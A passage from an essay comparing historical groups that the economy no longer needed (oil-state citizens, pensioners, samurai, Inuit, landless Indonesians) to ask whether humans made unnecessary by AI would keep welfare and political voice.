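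Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo replied in 2011 that comparing different countries could mislead. Saudi Arabia is less democratic than Denmark, but it was also less democratic before anyone found oil there. Haber and Menaldo followed 168 countries from as early as 1800 until 2006, and checked whether each became less democratic, compared with neighbours that had no oil or mineral income, as its own such income rose. They found no general tendency for this to happen, and in some tests oil seemed to help democracy.

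Ross and Jørgen Juel Andersen then went back to Haber and Menaldo's data. They pointed out that until the 1970s foreign companies kept much of the profit from oil, so it could not free rulers from depending on their people. When they looked only at the decades after governments took over their oilfields, dictatorships with oil were less likely to become democracies. This plausibly reconciles the results, but it leaves only about thirty years of evidence, much of it from the same few countries in the Middle East.

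The dispute is mostly about whether people without a vote can still win one when their rulers no longer depend on taxing them, and the evidence from after 1980 suggests that it becomes harder. Neither side claims that oil destroys established democracies in rich countries. Norway found oil in 1969 and is as democratic as it was before. Even the richest oil state needs foreign workers, foreign buyers and usually a foreign army to protect it, so it is still some way from needing no one.

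### Pensioners, children and old elites

Optimists have better examples than Qatar. Barnett and his co-authors point out that farming families once put children to work from the age of five. As machines made their work unnecessary, parents sent them to school, and governments banned most child labour. Public spending on pensions, health care, families and the unemployed rose from less than 10 per cent of national income in the early twentieth century to between 15 and 35 per cent in rich countries today. Barnett and his colleagues argue that the rich would already have blocked redistribution if they could.

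This record counts against any simple claim that societies abandon people who do not work. But children and pensioners belong to families whose working members the economy still needs. Children have parents who vote, earn wages and care deeply about them, and most working people have elderly parents and expect to grow old themselves.

Pensioners also have votes, but votes can do little to protect them when the money comes from elsewhere. Between 2010 and 2018, Greek governments repeatedly cut pensions because foreign lenders, who answered to voters in other countries, made it a condition of their loans. Greek pensioners voted, marched and in 2015 helped elect a party that had promised to stop the cuts, but within months that party agreed to more of them.

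Former elites had more to lose than pensioners, and some lost much of their income. Japan's samurai were hereditary warriors who lived on stipends. After the government introduced conscription in 1873, it no longer needed a warrior class, whose stipends took up about a third of its revenue. In 1876 it replaced the stipends with bonds, which paid many poorer samurai too little to live on. The next year tens of thousands of samurai rebelled, and the conscripts defeated them. But most samurai avoided destitution. Many became officials, policemen, teachers or businessmen, and the ministers who abolished the stipends were former samurai themselves.

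British aristocrats fared better. Cheap American grain cut their rents from the 1870s, and the House of Lords lost its veto over laws in 1911, but nobody confiscated their estates. Some married into newly rich families, since a title could still appeal to the daughter of an American railway owner. Optimists conclude that a class can lose its power and stay comfortable, but this depends on who takes over. Russia's aristocrats lost everything within a year or two of 1917.

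*Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024) argues that owners would probably fall behind even if everyone respected their property. By owning a small piece of every company, people might do better than Britain's landed families did in the Industrial Revolution, but the essay predicts new kinds of capital, such as AI systems and even minds, that outsiders may find hard to understand or buy. If a family's fortune grows by 3 per cent a year and the economy by 20 per cent, then after 30 years the family is 2.4 times as rich, but its share of all wealth has fallen by 99 per cent. It could buy more of anything that had not risen in price, but it would have very little influence.

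### Who protected people whom nobody needed

The table compares the main cases.

| Group | Needed? | Treatment | Voice | Who protected them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great Lakes nations before 1815 | Yes, as hunters and allies | Trade, presents, frequent wars | Considerable | They did, by playing off rival empires |
| Great Lakes nations after 1815 | Less and less | Removal or reserves | Very little | A few officials and missionaries |
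| Inuit in Canada since 1945 | Hardly, as workers | Payments, at first with forced moves | Votes, courts, later self-government | Judges and other Canadian voters |
| Landless Indians | Little as workers, but yes as voters | Cheap grain, some paid work | Votes | Activists, judges and politicians |
| Landless Indonesians under Suharto | Little | Loss of land, with little help until 1998 | Almost none | Hardly anyone after 1965 |
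| Unemployed South Africans | No | Removals, then grants | Votes since 1994 | Relatives and unions, later their own votes |
| Gulf migrants | Yes, but easy to replace | Wages, risk of deportation | Almost none | Home governments, foreign campaigners |
| Gulf citizens | Little, as workers | Generous payments | Little, and in Kuwait less than before | Ruling families |
| Pensioners in rich democracies | No | Pensions and health care | Strong | Their own votes and working relatives |
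| Samurai after 1873 | No longer as warriors | Bonds in place of stipends | Lost as a class | Former samurai in government |

One hypothesis that would explain much of this pattern is that people the modern sector did not need survived, and sometimes did well, because people it did need defended them. Working Canadians cared what their government did to the Inuit. Miners and factory workers helped bring down apartheid for their unemployed relatives as well as for themselves. If so, this protection would fail in the no-need case, because no needed people would be left to provide it.

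The Gulf states do not fit this hypothesis. Their citizens live well because their rulers pay them, and the rulers' power comes from owning the oil and commanding the army, not from doing work that the oilfields need. So the protectors did not have to be needed themselves, provided that they had some hold over the modern sector through work, votes, ownership or force. This broader version of the hypothesis implies that people whom an AI-run economy does not need have a chance of living well as long as some humans still control the AI, but little chance of ever having a say. *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI* warns of such an outcome, a static society under a permanent ruling caste, where most people might still be comfortable.

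Some peoples got by without any protector. In *The Art of Not Being Governed*, the political scientist James Scott describes the highlands of Southeast Asia as a refuge where people escaped taxes, conscription and slavery for centuries. Steep hills and bad roads kept the lowland states out. The highlanders had no influence over those states but governed themselves. Scott thinks this became much harder after the Second World War, when governments had roads, aircraft and telephones. An AI-run economy could reach remote places far more easily than any lowland king, so people could live this way only where it had no use for their land.

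History cannot fully test the hypothesis, because every modern sector so far has needed many people, so whoever protected the weak was bound to be useful to somebody, whether or not that usefulness was why the protection worked. Cases where a group lost its protectors are better evidence. Landless Indonesians had few defenders after the killings of 1965. The Great Lakes nations lost their land within a generation of losing their British ally. In Kuwait, citizens have kept their payments for more than two years without a parliament, which counts against the hypothesis, though two years is not long.

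Allies the state needed would protect an unneeded group only if they also cared about it. The Indonesian state needed its soldiers in 1965, and they did the killing. Most protectors cared for reasons such as kinship, religion, shared citizenship or shame at what their own government was doing. None of these cases is a precedent for protection by AI systems that cared about people. In all of them, humans decided whether an unneeded group would live, and they could imagine being in its place.
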